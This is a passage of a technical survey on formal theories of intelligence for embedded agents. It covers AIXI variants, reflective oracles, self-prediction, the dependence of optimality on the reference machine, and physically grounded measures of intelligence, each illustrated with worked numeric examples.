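An example with invented numbers shows how the model accounts for the effects of computing. Suppose a program that does nothing has a 10% chance of losing its heart at each step, so it survives nine more steps on average. A second program spends five steps working out and building a shield. The work disturbs nearby cells and raises the risk to 15% per step, but the finished shield lowers it to 1%. The second program survives about 47 steps on average. If the work took 25 steps, it would survive only about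 7, and doing nothing would be better. The definition has no separate penalty for thinking, which can shorten survival here because of what happens to the grid while the agent thinks.

The model also avoids a self-reference problem. An embedded agent that calculates the consequences of its actions should include the effects of that calculation, then the effects of calculating those effects, and so on. Orseau and Ring instead rank programs by what happens when the environment runs them, so the best program may or may not reason about itself.

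However, the definition gives almost no information about what the best program is like. Wyeth and Hutter accept that it seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it makes too few assumptions to be a useful theory of intelligence. Orseau and Ring themselves write that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", where ρ stands for the universe we live in.

### When the environment can read the code

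When the environment contains the agent's code, no reward-seeking agent can be asymptotically as good as every other agent in all environments. For any program π, Orseau and Ring describe an environment that gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent's code is π, and 1 forever if it is any other program.

This argument resembles Lattimore and Hutter's earlier proof that no computable policy is asymptotically optimal, but the environment has less to compute. Their environment had to run the agent's policy, so the proof didn't cover incomputable policies. An environment that can read code only has to compare two strings, which it can do even if an outside oracle runs the agent or the agent randomizes its actions.

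The example also shows that a policy no longer has a value of its own, because adding a line of code that does nothing can change a program's reward. We can only assign values to programs, or to the physical systems that run them.

Such environments don't rule out an agent that is best on average. To single out a program with 1,000 patternless bits, an environment needs about 1,000 bits of its own, so a prior like AIXI's would give it a weight of around 10⁻³⁰¹, too small to affect the program's average score much. Environments that respond to something many programs have in common are more worrying and more realistic.

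### Two games that AIXItl loses

Suppose a robot carries goods worth $1 and a trader carries goods worth $100. The trader will swap only with proof that the robot will hand over its goods. The trader can't simulate a large program, so it checks the first few memory cells of the robot's computer and trades only if they contain a short standard program that hands over the goods before doing anything else. The robot plays this game many times, and its memory carries over between games.

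A small program written for this game copies the standard instructions into the right cells, makes the trade, reloads itself, and gets $100 every time. When AIXItl runs on the same computer and controls the robot's movements, the cells that the trader checks contain part of AIXItl's code, which none of its actions can change. So AIXItl never gets more than $1, however long it plays and however high its limits on program length and time are.

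In a second game, the robot can cooperate with an opponent or exploit it, but working out how to exploit it takes a long calculation. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate. If the robot exploits a cooperating opponent, it gets 3 and the opponent gets nothing. If the opponent defects, each gets 1. The opponent measures the temperature of the robot's computer and defects whenever it rises. A one-line program that always cooperates earns 200 over 100 rounds. AIXItl earns 100 even if it cooperates every time, because it runs a vast number of programs before each action, which heats the computer.

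Hutter's theorem about AIXItl is still true. It compares programs by the actions they recommend and assumes that nothing else about them affects the reward. In these games, the contents of the memory and the temperature of the processor also affect the reward.

The code-reading environment shows that we can design a game against any agent, but that isn't a reason to dismiss these two games, because neither singles out AIXItl. The trader applies the same test to every program, and the opponent would react to heat from any computer. People can't rewrite their brains or stop producing body heat either, but this matters little because AIXItl should be compared with other programs on the same computer, and very simple ones win both games.

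A better objection is that the first game's wiring is at fault, since AIXItl could pass the trader's test if its actions could write to its own code. But once it had rewritten itself, the computer might no longer be running AIXItl, and the theorems about AIXItl wouldn't apply to its replacement. An agent that learns by trying things would also probably overwrite itself with something useless early on. A designer could add a protected backup that restores AIXItl after every experiment. AIXItl could then recover from many of its mistakes, but it still wouldn't understand that it wouldn't survive losing the backup.

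AIXI can represent one consequence of having a body, which is that its code might be replaced. This qualifies Orseau and Ring's claim that AIXI can't predict changes to its own code even in principle. AIXI's hypothesis class includes environments that ignore its actions after a certain event and let some computable program control the robot from then on. In such an environment, AIXI could calculate the effects of being replaced. But the hypothesis must have enough weight before the event happens, and until then it predicts the same percepts as hypotheses in which the event is harmless. AIXI also always plans as if it will choose every later action.

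### Exploring a world that can destroy the explorer

An agent that can overwrite its own code faces a version of the danger that Cohen and colleagues studied. They prove that an asymptotically optimal agent has to keep trying everything, so it is eventually destroyed or loses the ability to destroy itself, provided its true environment doesn't offer near-maximal rewards forever. If one of the things it tries has a 1% chance of destroying it each time, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts.

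The theorem covers any event that the agent keeps having a chance to cause, so it doesn't depend on a definition of destruction. For an agent with access to its own memory, such events include replacing its code with nonsense. But the theorem still uses Alexei's framework, in which the policy goes on choosing actions after the destruction, even if they no longer have any effect.

AIXI can avoid this fate because it may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, and a second action gives 0 until an unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of one half to the date never coming and one quarter to its having come already. If each round counts 10% less than the one before, trying the second action once at the start is worth at least 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it in round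 100 and gets nothing, the probability that the date will never come rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent takes the safe action from then on. It may miss the higher reward, but Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable when exploring can be fatal.

### Why AIXI is outside its own hypothesis class

AIXI's hypotheses are all computable or semicomputable environments, but its policy is not computable. So an environment whose percepts depend on what an AIXI agent does is generally not among those hypotheses. As Genewein and colleagues point out, AIXI therefore can't represent itself, or other AIXI agents, as part of its environment. The guarantee that its predictions converge to the truth doesn't apply in these cases.

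Restricting the class to fast programs doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the hypotheses are programs of up to 100 bits that run for t steps per round. An agent that runs them all needs about 10³⁰ × t steps per round. Unless there is a shortcut, an environment that contains this agent needs at least as many steps, so the environment isn't in the class.

Wyeth and Hutter examine the most direct remedy, having the agent predict its own actions the same way it predicts its percepts. Their "joint AIXI" uses a universal distribution over whole histories, including actions, and chooses the actions that maximise expected reward under it.

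In joint AIXI, the agent's own choices are evidence about the world it is in, which is characteristic of evidential decision theory. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight and make the same predictions about percepts, but the first gives a probability of 0.9 to the agent's going left and the second gives 0.1. If the agent goes left, the weight of the first hypothesis rises to 0.9 in joint AIXI. In AIXI the weights stay equal, because its hypotheses only have to predict percepts.

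When the universe computes the agent, a very simple environment can also become hard to learn. In one such environment, each percept is a copy of the agent's last action, either 0 or 1. If AIXI gives this environment a prior weight of 1/1,000, the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts can never fall below 1/1,000, whatever actions it takes. AIXI can therefore give a correct percept a probability of one half or less at most nine times.

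Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's distribution has no such protection, because for some endless sequence of actions, the product of the probabilities it gives to the correct percepts goes to zero. For example, if the distribution kept giving the correct percept a probability of 0.9, the product would be below 0.00003 after 100 rounds and would keep shrinking toward zero.

The fault lies partly in the fact that the probabilities of the two percepts can add up to less than one, because some programs in the mixture stop printing. Suppose the correct percept has a probability of 0.6, the wrong one has 0.001, and the remaining 0.399 is the probability that the history ends there. If we rescale the first two so that they add up to one, the correct percept gets 0.998. With this normalisation, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic computable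 environment in which the interaction never ends, whatever actions the agent takes.

Neither theorem shows how well joint AIXI would act. The failure requires a particular incomputable sequence of actions, and joint AIXI might never choose it. The positive result gives no rate of convergence, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance.

The distinction matters for current AI models because they often learn from transcripts containing both sides of a conversation. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) points out that modelling actions and responses jointly doesn't by itself give a model the guarantees of one that predicts responses to given actions.

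### A world larger than any agent in it

*The World Is Bigger!* starts from a finite agent instead of an unlimited one. The agent's environment is "universal-local", which means that it can simulate any algorithm but each small part changes only in response to nearby parts. The Game of Life is an example. The agent is an automaton made of finitely many cells, some for input, some for output and the rest for its internal state.

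The number of internal cells limits which patterns of behaviour an agent can produce. An agent with ten two-valued cells has 1,024 internal states. If its input never changes, it must return to an earlier state within 1,024 steps and then repeat itself forever. An agent with more cells can go longer before repeating, but the environment can always contain patterns that are too complex for it.

The paper then proposes a goal for such agents, called interactivity:

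$$\mathbb I=K(\text{future behaviour})-K(\text{future behaviour}\mid\text{past behaviour})$$

K is the length of the shortest program that prints the behaviour, and in the second term that program also receives the past behaviour as input. An agent that outputs 1,000 zeros has an interactivity near zero because both terms are small. An agent that outputs 1,000 fresh coin tosses also scores near zero because both terms are about 1,000. An agent that repeats 1,000 random bits it received earlier scores about 1,000, since the first term is about 1,000 and the second is tiny. Doing this from memory takes about 1,000 two-valued cells. The paper proves that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity.

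Its "big world" theorem adds that an interactivity-seeking agent is suboptimal if it stops learning. This follows largely from the practical version of interactivity the theorem uses, which compares the errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of a frozen copy. If the agent stops learning, the two predictors are the same and it scores zero. The theorem doesn't show that a finite agent with some other goal must keep learning. For example, if pressing one lever always brings the maximum reward, a one-state automaton that presses it forever is optimal.

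The goal is still hard to pursue in practice. In experiments where agents observed only their own actions, networks with standard nonlinear units failed to sustain their interactivity, while deep networks with linear units sustained it and reached higher levels with more layers.

### Reflective oracles

The remaining proposals leave the agent's computing power unlimited and enlarge its hypothesis class until the class contains the agent. This seems impossible at first, because adding incomputable environments to the class may make the best agent for it even harder to compute, which would leave that agent outside the class again.

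In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way around this, called a reflective oracle. An oracle is an imaginary device that answers certain questions in one step. A program can ask a reflective oracle whether a given machine, on a given input, outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. That machine may use the same oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is smaller, but it may answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

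The oracle's random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program can query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. A definite yes or no would be wrong. But if the oracle returns yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, so a random answer is allowed.

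A reflective oracle doesn't solve the halting problem. Suppose a machine runs some program and outputs 1 if the program halts. If the program never halts, the machine outputs nothing, and the oracle may treat the missing output as a 1 or a 0. A yes from the oracle therefore doesn't prove that the program halts. This weakness allows some reflective oracles to be limit-computable.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) studies the class of environments that a machine can compute with such an oracle. The class includes every computable environment, and with a suitable oracle, every environment in it is limit-computable. A machine with the oracle can also compute the best policy for a Bayesian mixture over the class. Ties between actions caused trouble for AIXI but are harmless here, because the oracle can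 break a tie at random and either choice is optimal.

An environment can therefore contain an optimal agent and still be in that agent's hypothesis class. An exactly optimal policy is also limit-computable, which nobody has shown for AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter call this "reflective AIXI" an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness.

It also solves a problem in game theory. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they don't. Each player wants to predict the other, who is trying to do the same. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer asked how players could all give positive probability to one another's actual strategies, a condition they called a "grain of truth". For a long time, theorists knew how to meet this condition only for small classes of strategies.

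Wyeth and colleagues prove that players who use the oracle's class have a grain of truth. If Bayesian players know the rules of a repeated game, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies with heavy discounting, for example, they come to show each side about half the time. If players don't know the rules, or even that other players exist, they can use Thompson sampling. Then, in any computable game, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of the best response goes to one.

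Wyeth and colleagues' convergence result appears to conflict with an earlier impossibility theorem by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. Foster and Young add a small random amount to each player's rewards, so two actions almost never have exactly the same value. A rational player then has no reason to randomise, and in matching pennies a player who doesn't randomise is either predictable or wrongly predicted by the opponent. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this problem because their class is countable and excludes such arbitrary changes. The oracle can also make two actions exactly equal in value. Their result therefore depends on this exact equality, as well as on all players using the same oracle.

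### Agents that predict themselves

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed a different variant, Self-AIXI, in 2023. AIXI plans by assuming that it will choose the best action in every later round. Self-AIXI predicts its later actions from its past behaviour, and chooses the current action that is best given those predictions:

$$\pi_S(h)\in\arg\max_a V_\xi^\zeta(h\,a)$$

Here ξ is a mixture of environments and ζ is a mixture of policies that the agent might turn out to have.

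Suppose an agent can take a reward of 0.5 or enter a room with two switches. It knows that the left switch gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives nothing. AIXI values the room at 1, because it assumes that it will press the left switch. If Self-AIXI gives only a 30% probability to pressing the left switch, it values the room at 0.3 and takes the 0.5. It would have pressed the left switch once inside, but it never learns this because it stays out.

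So it isn't obvious that Self-AIXI acts like an optimal planner. Catt and colleagues argued that it does, but they assumed that it considers its actual policy possible, without constructing a class for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues point out that reflective oracles provide such a class, and with it a limit-computable agent whose beliefs about its own policy are consistent.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends self-prediction to groups of agents. Each agent has beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, so its beliefs about itself and about others can be correlated.

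The difference is clearest when an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. With the payoffs used earlier (3 each if both cooperate, −3 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and −5 for the cooperator if only one defects), defecting gives the agent 2 more whatever the copy does. But if the agent thinks the copy will make the same choice with probability q, cooperating has an expected payoff of 8q − 5 and defecting has 5 − 8q, so the agent cooperates when q is above 0.625.

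The paper derives such correlations from the universal prior. Describing a universe with two unrelated agents, each with a 1,000-bit program, takes about 2,000 bits, while describing one with two copies of the same agent takes only slightly more than 1,000. The prior therefore gives far more weight to universes whose agents resemble one another. Joint AIXI also treats its actions as evidence, but here reflective oracles ensure that the actual universe is in the hypothesis class.

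Given this, the agents' predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually happens, and their behaviour approaches what the paper calls a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. An agent can still have wrong beliefs about actions it never takes, which weakens the result. Whether this behaviour is rational is also disputed. A causal decision theorist would still defect against the copy, arguing that cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate.

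### From oracles to working approximations

Reflective AIXI, the repaired version of Self-AIXI and the agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* all rely on reflective oracles. Their hypothesis classes include every computable environment or universe, so no ordinary program can compute their beliefs exactly. A limit-computable oracle allows ever better approximations but, like any limit computation, gives no guarantee of how long a given accuracy will take. The theorems assume that the environment does not advance until the agent has the finished answer.

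The oracle's answers also use no energy. These agents can represent an environment that contains another agent just like them, but the theorems ignore the physical effects of the agents' calculations. If a real computer replaced the oracle, the opponent that measures temperature would still detect it. Wyeth and Hutter note that reflective AIXI's unbounded computation also makes it unclear how the agent would treat the possibility of improving itself.

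Suwandi examines agents that plan with a learned approximation of a universal predictor. Suppose the approximation's average training loss is 0.001 bits per episode higher than the ideal predictor's, the true environment has a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, and the agent's plan makes some situations up to ten times as likely as they were in training. The ideal predictor's total squared error in the true environment is then at most about 14, while the bound for the approximation is about 7,900. Since the error in one round can't exceed 2, the larger bound is uninformative for lives shorter than about 3,900 rounds.

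The bound is large because training may leave nearly all the remaining error in rare environments, and planning can lead the agent to situations that were rare in training. Suwandi proves that errors do grow this way in some computable environments, even when the predictor is computable.

The guarantee is stronger for averages over the whole mixture. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent has a 2% chance of entering a situation that its plan makes more than 100 times as likely as it was in training. With the same training loss, its estimate of the plan's average value is off by at most about 0.21. Suwandi's model separates the agent's policy from the environment it predicts, so these bounds don't cover agents that must also predict themselves.

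## Can an agent be optimal without reference to a machine?

The theorems so far depend on machines in two ways. Whether an agent is boundedly optimal depends on the machine that runs its program. AIXI's definition doesn't include a machine to run it, but its prior depends on the choice of reference machine. If that choice is arbitrary, so is the choice of the best agent. Some theorists have therefore looked for a privileged reference machine, and others for a definition of optimality that doesn't need one.

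### Why prediction barely depends on the machine

The length of the shortest program that prints a string x, called its Kolmogorov complexity K(x), varies between machines. But a universal machine U can run programs written for another machine V if we first give it an interpreter for V, so the shortest program on U is never longer than the shortest program on V plus the interpreter. The same is true in the other direction. There is therefore a constant c, the same for every x, such that

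$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c$$

This is the invariance theorem, and Leike and Hutter explain why it is reassuring for prediction. A predictor with a universal prior makes at most about K(x) mistakes on a computable sequence x of zeros and ones. Suppose K(x) is 500 bits on one machine, and a second machine needs a 2,000-bit interpreter to run the first one's programs. A predictor on the second machine then makes at most about 2,500 mistakes, however long the sequence is. Over a million predictions, that is an error rate of at most about 0.25%.

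The choice of universal machine matters more when the string is short. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that for any short string and any finite continuation, some universal machine predicts that continuation. The predictions stop depending on the machine only as the string gets longer.

An agent can't rely on evidence to correct its mistakes, because the evidence it sees depends on what it does. A forecaster who wrongly expects sunshine still sees the rain, but an agent that wrongly expects a disaster if it presses the right button never presses it, and so never learns that it was wrong.

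### Dogmatic priors

Leike and Hutter use this difference to prove that AIXI has no invariance theorem. Choose any computable policy π, such as "always press left", and start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ. Now construct an environment ν that produces the percepts ξ predicts for as long as the agent follows π. If the agent ever does anything else, ν sends it to hell, where every reward is 0. The new prior is

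$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This still gives every environment in the class a positive weight, so it is a valid universal prior. But an AIXI that uses it follows π for as long as it expects a value of more than ε from doing so:

1. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same percepts. No observation can change their relative weights, so ν keeps a probability of 1/(1 + ε).
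2. Following π is worth whatever ξ predicts, since ν behaves in the same way.
3. Doing anything else is worth 0 if ν is true and at most 1 otherwise, so it is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

Suppose ε is 0.001 and the agent faces the generous machine from the button game, where the left button pays 0.5 and the right button pays 0.8 on average. Once the agent has learned the left button's payoff, it expects 0.5 per round from that button and less than 0.001 from trying the right one. So it presses left forever, and its predictions about the left button are accurate.

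Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior, because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to an arbitrary ideology. In a game where the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only every third bit right. This policy earns a third of the maximum, while tossing a coin would earn half on average.

The reference machine for such a prior can be close to an ordinary one. With ε = 0.001, it needs only ten extra bits to run an ordinary machine's programs. Those ten bits raise the limit on a predictor's mistakes by about ten, but they can determine every action AIXI takes.

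Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference prior", under which all policies are optimal for an agent that lives for m rounds. The reference machine reads the first m bits of every program as a key. In each round, one bit of the key determines whether the environment receives the action the agent chose or the other of its two actions. All keys are equally likely, and one round's bit gives no information about the next, so both actions always have the same expected result. The machine has to be chosen to suit the agent's lifetime, because the proof fails if the agent lives longer than m rounds.

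Some agents are immune to dogmatic priors. An agent that cares only about its next reward will abandon the ideology whenever it expects the ideology's next guess to be wrong, because it doesn't care about any later rewards it might lose. In ergodic Markov decision processes, a mixture agent whose horizon keeps growing learns to act optimally whatever its prior weights are. The exploring agent BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal for any reference machine, but it has to explore by taking actions that it considers very likely to lose reward or be dangerous.

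### Legg-Hutter intelligence

In Hibbard's result, the choice of reference machine let one environment account for half of the Legg-Hutter score. Leike and Hutter show that the score can depend almost entirely on that choice.

Every version of AIXI scores close to 0 under some reference machine. For example, the machine's prior can give a weight of 0.99 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and every policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99.

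We can also keep the measure fixed and give AIXI a dogmatic prior for a sufficiently bad policy, in which case it scores almost as low as any agent can. Conversely, every computable policy, including doing nothing, comes within ε of the highest possible score on some reference machine.

AIXI still has the highest score on the machine that defines its prior. Since every policy satisfies ordinary Pareto optimality, Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is "a relative theory".

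### Natural machines and prior knowledge

One reply is to exclude dogmatic machines as unnatural, since nobody would choose one by accident. Leike agrees that the machines behind these priors are unnatural, but it is hard to define a natural machine in general.

In 2010, Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal machines using a random walk from one machine to another, where a move is more likely if the interpreter it requires is short. If the proportion of time spent at each machine settled down, machines with large proportions could reasonably be called natural, but no such stable distribution exists.

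Another idea is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen machine and a standard one. Leike and Hutter point out that this only moves the problem to the choice of the standard machine. The requirement would also fail to exclude dogmatic machines with simple policies. An interpreter that simulates a dogmatic machine on the standard one must include a description of its policy π, which is long if the policy is complicated but takes very few bits for a policy like "always press left".

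*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) discusses the choice of reference machine for a practical intelligence test. It considers a machine with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, which would favour agents suited to the real world, but uses a very simple machine for its first tests. Sunehag describes earlier work with Hutter that starts from one reference machine and constructs better ones, on which useful programs are short. This method still needs a first machine and a utility function to determine which programs are useful.

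Another reply is to give the agent so much data that its prior hardly matters. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests putting existing knowledge, perhaps all of science, before the agent's observations, which makes the combined string long enough that predictions depend little on the machine. Similarly, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* predicts that AIXI will score highly on any reference machine if it can train on samples before the test. This is plausible for a test, because the samples and the test questions come from the same machine.

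Data helps less with an agent's actions. A record of someone safely pressing the right button rules out an environment where the first press leads to hell, but not one where hell begins with the first press after the record ends. If we choose the reference machine after seeing the data, we can give that second environment as much weight as we like. A lot of data can therefore correct many accidental biases in a machine chosen beforehand, but it doesn't give us an invariance theorem for action.

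### Computational dualism

Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, argues that the trouble with AIXI is a symptom of a mistake about software in general. The argument has five steps:

1. Software does nothing until an interpreter runs it. If f₁ is the software, f₂ the interpreter and f₃ the environment in which we judge success, the result is f₃(f₂(f₁)).
2. Changing the interpreter can change the result, even if the software stays the same.
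3. The optimality claims for AIXI are about f₁, but Leike and Hutter showed that they depend on f₂.
4. Claims about the performance of software alone are therefore subjective.
5. Much of AI theory makes such claims, because it treats intelligence as a property of software.

Bennett calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that mind and body were separate substances that interacted through the pineal gland. To avoid it, Bennett proposes describing software, hardware and environment as one system.

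The first two steps are correct. If a program outputs a 1, one robot may be wired to press the left button and another to press the right. But the third step combines two different uses of a machine. In Leike and Hutter's proofs, the reference machine doesn't run the agent. If we change the reference machine but keep the policy fixed, the policy still takes the same actions and gets the same rewards in every environment, and only the weight of each environment in its average score changes. Bennett presents the three functions as an informal analogy, and they don't capture this distinction.

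The fourth step also needs more support, because a value can be relative without being subjective. A car's speed is relative to the road, but anyone can measure it once we specify the road. Russell and Subramanian's value for a program on a particular machine is relative in the same way. Bennett's argument is a good objection to claims about a program that don't specify a machine, but bounded optimality specifies one. Orseau and Ring's space-time-embedded agents also avoid the objection, because the environment runs their code.

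### Weakness instead of simplicity

Bennett's alternative begins with a set of states that the world could be in. A fact is any set of states, namely those in which it is true. An "abstraction layer" is a finite vocabulary of facts, such as all the facts about one particular computer. A statement is a set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together. Its extension contains every statement that includes all of its facts, and its "weakness" is the size of that extension:

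$$E_l=\{y\in L: l\subseteq y\},\qquad \text{weakness}(l)=|E_l|$$

L is the set of all statements in the vocabulary. A task consists of some inputs and the correct outputs, where an output is an input with zero or more facts added. A policy is a statement, and it is correct if it allows exactly the correct outputs. When several policies fit the examples seen so far, Bennett's agent chooses the weakest. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) defines the rival method as choosing the simplest statement, the one with the fewest facts.

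Suppose a sorting machine has to accept a large red block and reject a small blue one. Its vocabulary has two colours (red and blue) and three sizes (large, medium and small). The policies "red" and "large" both fit the examples. Each contains one fact, so they are equally simple. The extension of "red" has four statements (red alone and red with each of the three sizes), while the extension of "large" has three (large alone and large with each of the two colours). "Red" is therefore weaker, and the machine should accept small red blocks and reject large blue ones.

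*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) cites an earlier proof that no other way of choosing policies learns more efficiently from examples than choosing weak ones. It also reports that in experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing weak policies improved the rate of generalisation by 110–500% compared with choosing simple ones. The experiments are evidence that weakness is useful for such tasks, but whether it is optimal without reference to a machine depends on the vocabulary and the distribution of tasks.

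### Does the relativity come back?

If the sorting machine's vocabulary now has three colours (red, blue and green) and two sizes (large and small), the extension of "large" has four statements and that of "red" has three. The machine should therefore accept large blue blocks and reject small red ones. The examples and the meanings of "red" and "large" have not changed, so a change of vocabulary alone can reverse the ranking of two policies, just as a change of reference machine can.

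Bennett could reply that the vocabulary isn't arbitrary, because the sorting machine's sensors and circuits determine it. A claim about a particular body would then be objective, but only in the sense that a claim about a program on a particular processor is.

To compare bodies, Bennett uses the complete vocabulary, which contains every possible fact, and derives an upper bound on intelligence from it. In this vocabulary, the weakness of a single fact depends on how many states make it true, so the result still depends on how finely the theorist divides the world into states. If the theorist distinguishes three sizes and two colours, more states are red than large, but with two sizes and three colours the reverse is true. Bennett accepts that the bound cannot be reached in practice, because we can build only systems with finite vocabularies. As with AIXI, nobody can build the agent with the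 best claim to be optimal.

Bennett also assumes that all tasks in a vocabulary are equally likely, arguing that any other distribution would imply that the environment favours some goals over others. But a uniform distribution is a prior too, and it gives an agent very little to learn from. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with two functions, each belonging to its own small class of hypotheses. Using either class works well if its function is the true one. The paper connects this with the "No Free Lunch" result that no algorithm generalises well on most functions.

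The sorting machine has the same problem. The blocks come in two colours and two sizes, and the machine has not yet seen small red blocks or large blue ones. There are four possible tasks, because the correct rule may accept both of these kinds, only the small red blocks, only the large blue ones, or neither. The policies "red", "large" and the much stronger "red and large" are each correct for a different one of the four. If the tasks are equally likely, each policy has a one in four chance of being right.

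This is true in general if we apply Bennett's definition of a correct policy literally. A policy allows exactly one set of outputs for each set of inputs, so it can be correct for at most one task with those inputs. Weak policies are therefore correct for no more tasks than strong ones.

Weak policies do have an advantage if we count every task where the policy allows all the correct outputs, even if it also allows wrong ones. "Red" then succeeds in two of the four tasks, and "red and large" in only one. But by this standard, the machine gets credit for a policy that accepts blocks it should reject.

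### Physical costs and work budgets

Three papers from 2026 include the use of physical resources or limits on work in their basic definitions. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) defines intelligence as the goal-directed work an agent does per unit of information it irreversibly processes. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (Li, 2026) uses an agent's power supply to limit the complexity of its internal transitions. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) compares systems by the performance they can reach with different amounts of work.

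| Proposal | What physics fixes | What the theorist chooses | Main formal result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagan | Conservation laws, minimum energy for erasing information | Goal, time horizon, agent's boundary, which internal differences count | Lower bound on the energy needed to erase information |
| Li | Minimum heat per erased bit | Which observations count as equivalent, length of a time step, reference machine | A limit on complexity, introduced as a postulate |
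| Sunehag | Nothing directly, though the theorist may count physical operations | System boundary, how to count work, how to score answers, limit on input | A search that finds the least-work routine for given training tasks |

Fagan's measure is

$$\chi=\frac{W_{\text{causal}}}{I_{\text{irr}}}$$

The numerator compares what happens in the environment with what would have happened had the agent been passive, so an agent gets no credit for a landslide it didn't cause. The denominator measures how much information the agent irreversibly processes, in nats (about 1.44 bits each). Fagan extends Landauer's limit, which sets the minimum heat released when information is erased, to conserved quantities other than energy, such as angular momentum.

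Suppose a controller lifts a one-kilogram weight by one metre, which takes 9.8 joules of work. χ is about 14 joules per nat if we count only the erasure of the one bit that starts the motor, but about 0.000014 if we also count a million bits that the controller's software overwrites. Fagan proposes choosing the boundary and the level of description that maximise the agent's measured efficiency. This makes the choice less arbitrary, but the answer still depends on the goal.

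Fagan's lower bound is not an optimality theorem, because it doesn't identify an agent with the highest χ or show that one exists. The minimum energy needed to erase a nat sets no upper limit on how much useful work that nat can trigger.

Li's postulate is that an agent can make a transition between internal states only if the transition is simple enough:

$$K(\text{transition})\le B\approx\frac{P_{\max}\,\Delta t}{k_BT\ln 2}$$

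Here P is the agent's maximum power, Δt is the length of a time step, and the denominator is Landauer's minimum heat for erasing one bit. For a 20-watt brain at body temperature, B is about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Li argues that any agent under such a limit needs discrete, reusable symbols, much like a language.

The paper's abstract describes the limit as proved, but Landauer's principle doesn't imply it. The principle concerns the number of bits an operation erases, whereas K measures the length of the operation's shortest description. Setting a trillion-bit memory to zero has a short description but can erase a trillion bits. Rearranging the same bits in a fixed, randomly chosen order erases nothing, although the shortest description of that order typically needs nearly 40 trillion bits.

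Using K also makes the limit depend on a reference machine again, though a difference of a few thousand bits hardly matters when B is so large. Li's argument is about the kind of representation a bounded agent needs. It doesn't rank agents or prove any of them optimal.

Sunehag separates the two machines that Bennett's argument combines. A fixed reference machine measures the length of descriptions, and the system under evaluation does the work. The "depth" of an achievement is the least work the system needs when its input is at most s bits longer than the shortest description of a successful answer on the reference machine. If a second reference machine U′ changes the length of that description by at most c bits, then for s ≥ c

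$$d^{U'}(s+c)\le d^{U}(s)\le d^{U'}(s-c)$$

A small difference in length can still mean a large difference in work. In one of Sunehag's examples, a system searches for a particular string, and each bit of the string it receives as a hint halves the search. If changing the reference machine allows 20 more hint bits, the work falls by a factor of about a million.

"Grasp" avoids this problem because its definition doesn't use the reference machine. It is the set of performance levels a system can reach with a given amount of work and a given limit on input length. But we often can't use grasp to rank two systems. Suppose one chess engine plays well after 10 units of work and brilliantly after 1,000, while another takes 50 units to play well and 200 to play brilliantly. Each needs less work for one level of play, so neither dominates the other.

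Sunehag proves a limited optimality theorem. If there are finitely many training tasks with checkable answers, and program length is capped, a finite search can find the routine that solves all the tasks with the least total work. Some candidate programs never halt, so the system alternates between running each candidate and running an exhaustive method that is certain to finish.

If programs are penalized for length, the search doesn't need a maximum length. For example, if the exhaustive method takes 1,000 steps in total and each symbol adds a penalty of 10 steps, no program longer than 100 symbols can win. The winning routine is optimal for this system, these tasks and this way of counting work, but Sunehag points out that it may not save any work on future tasks.
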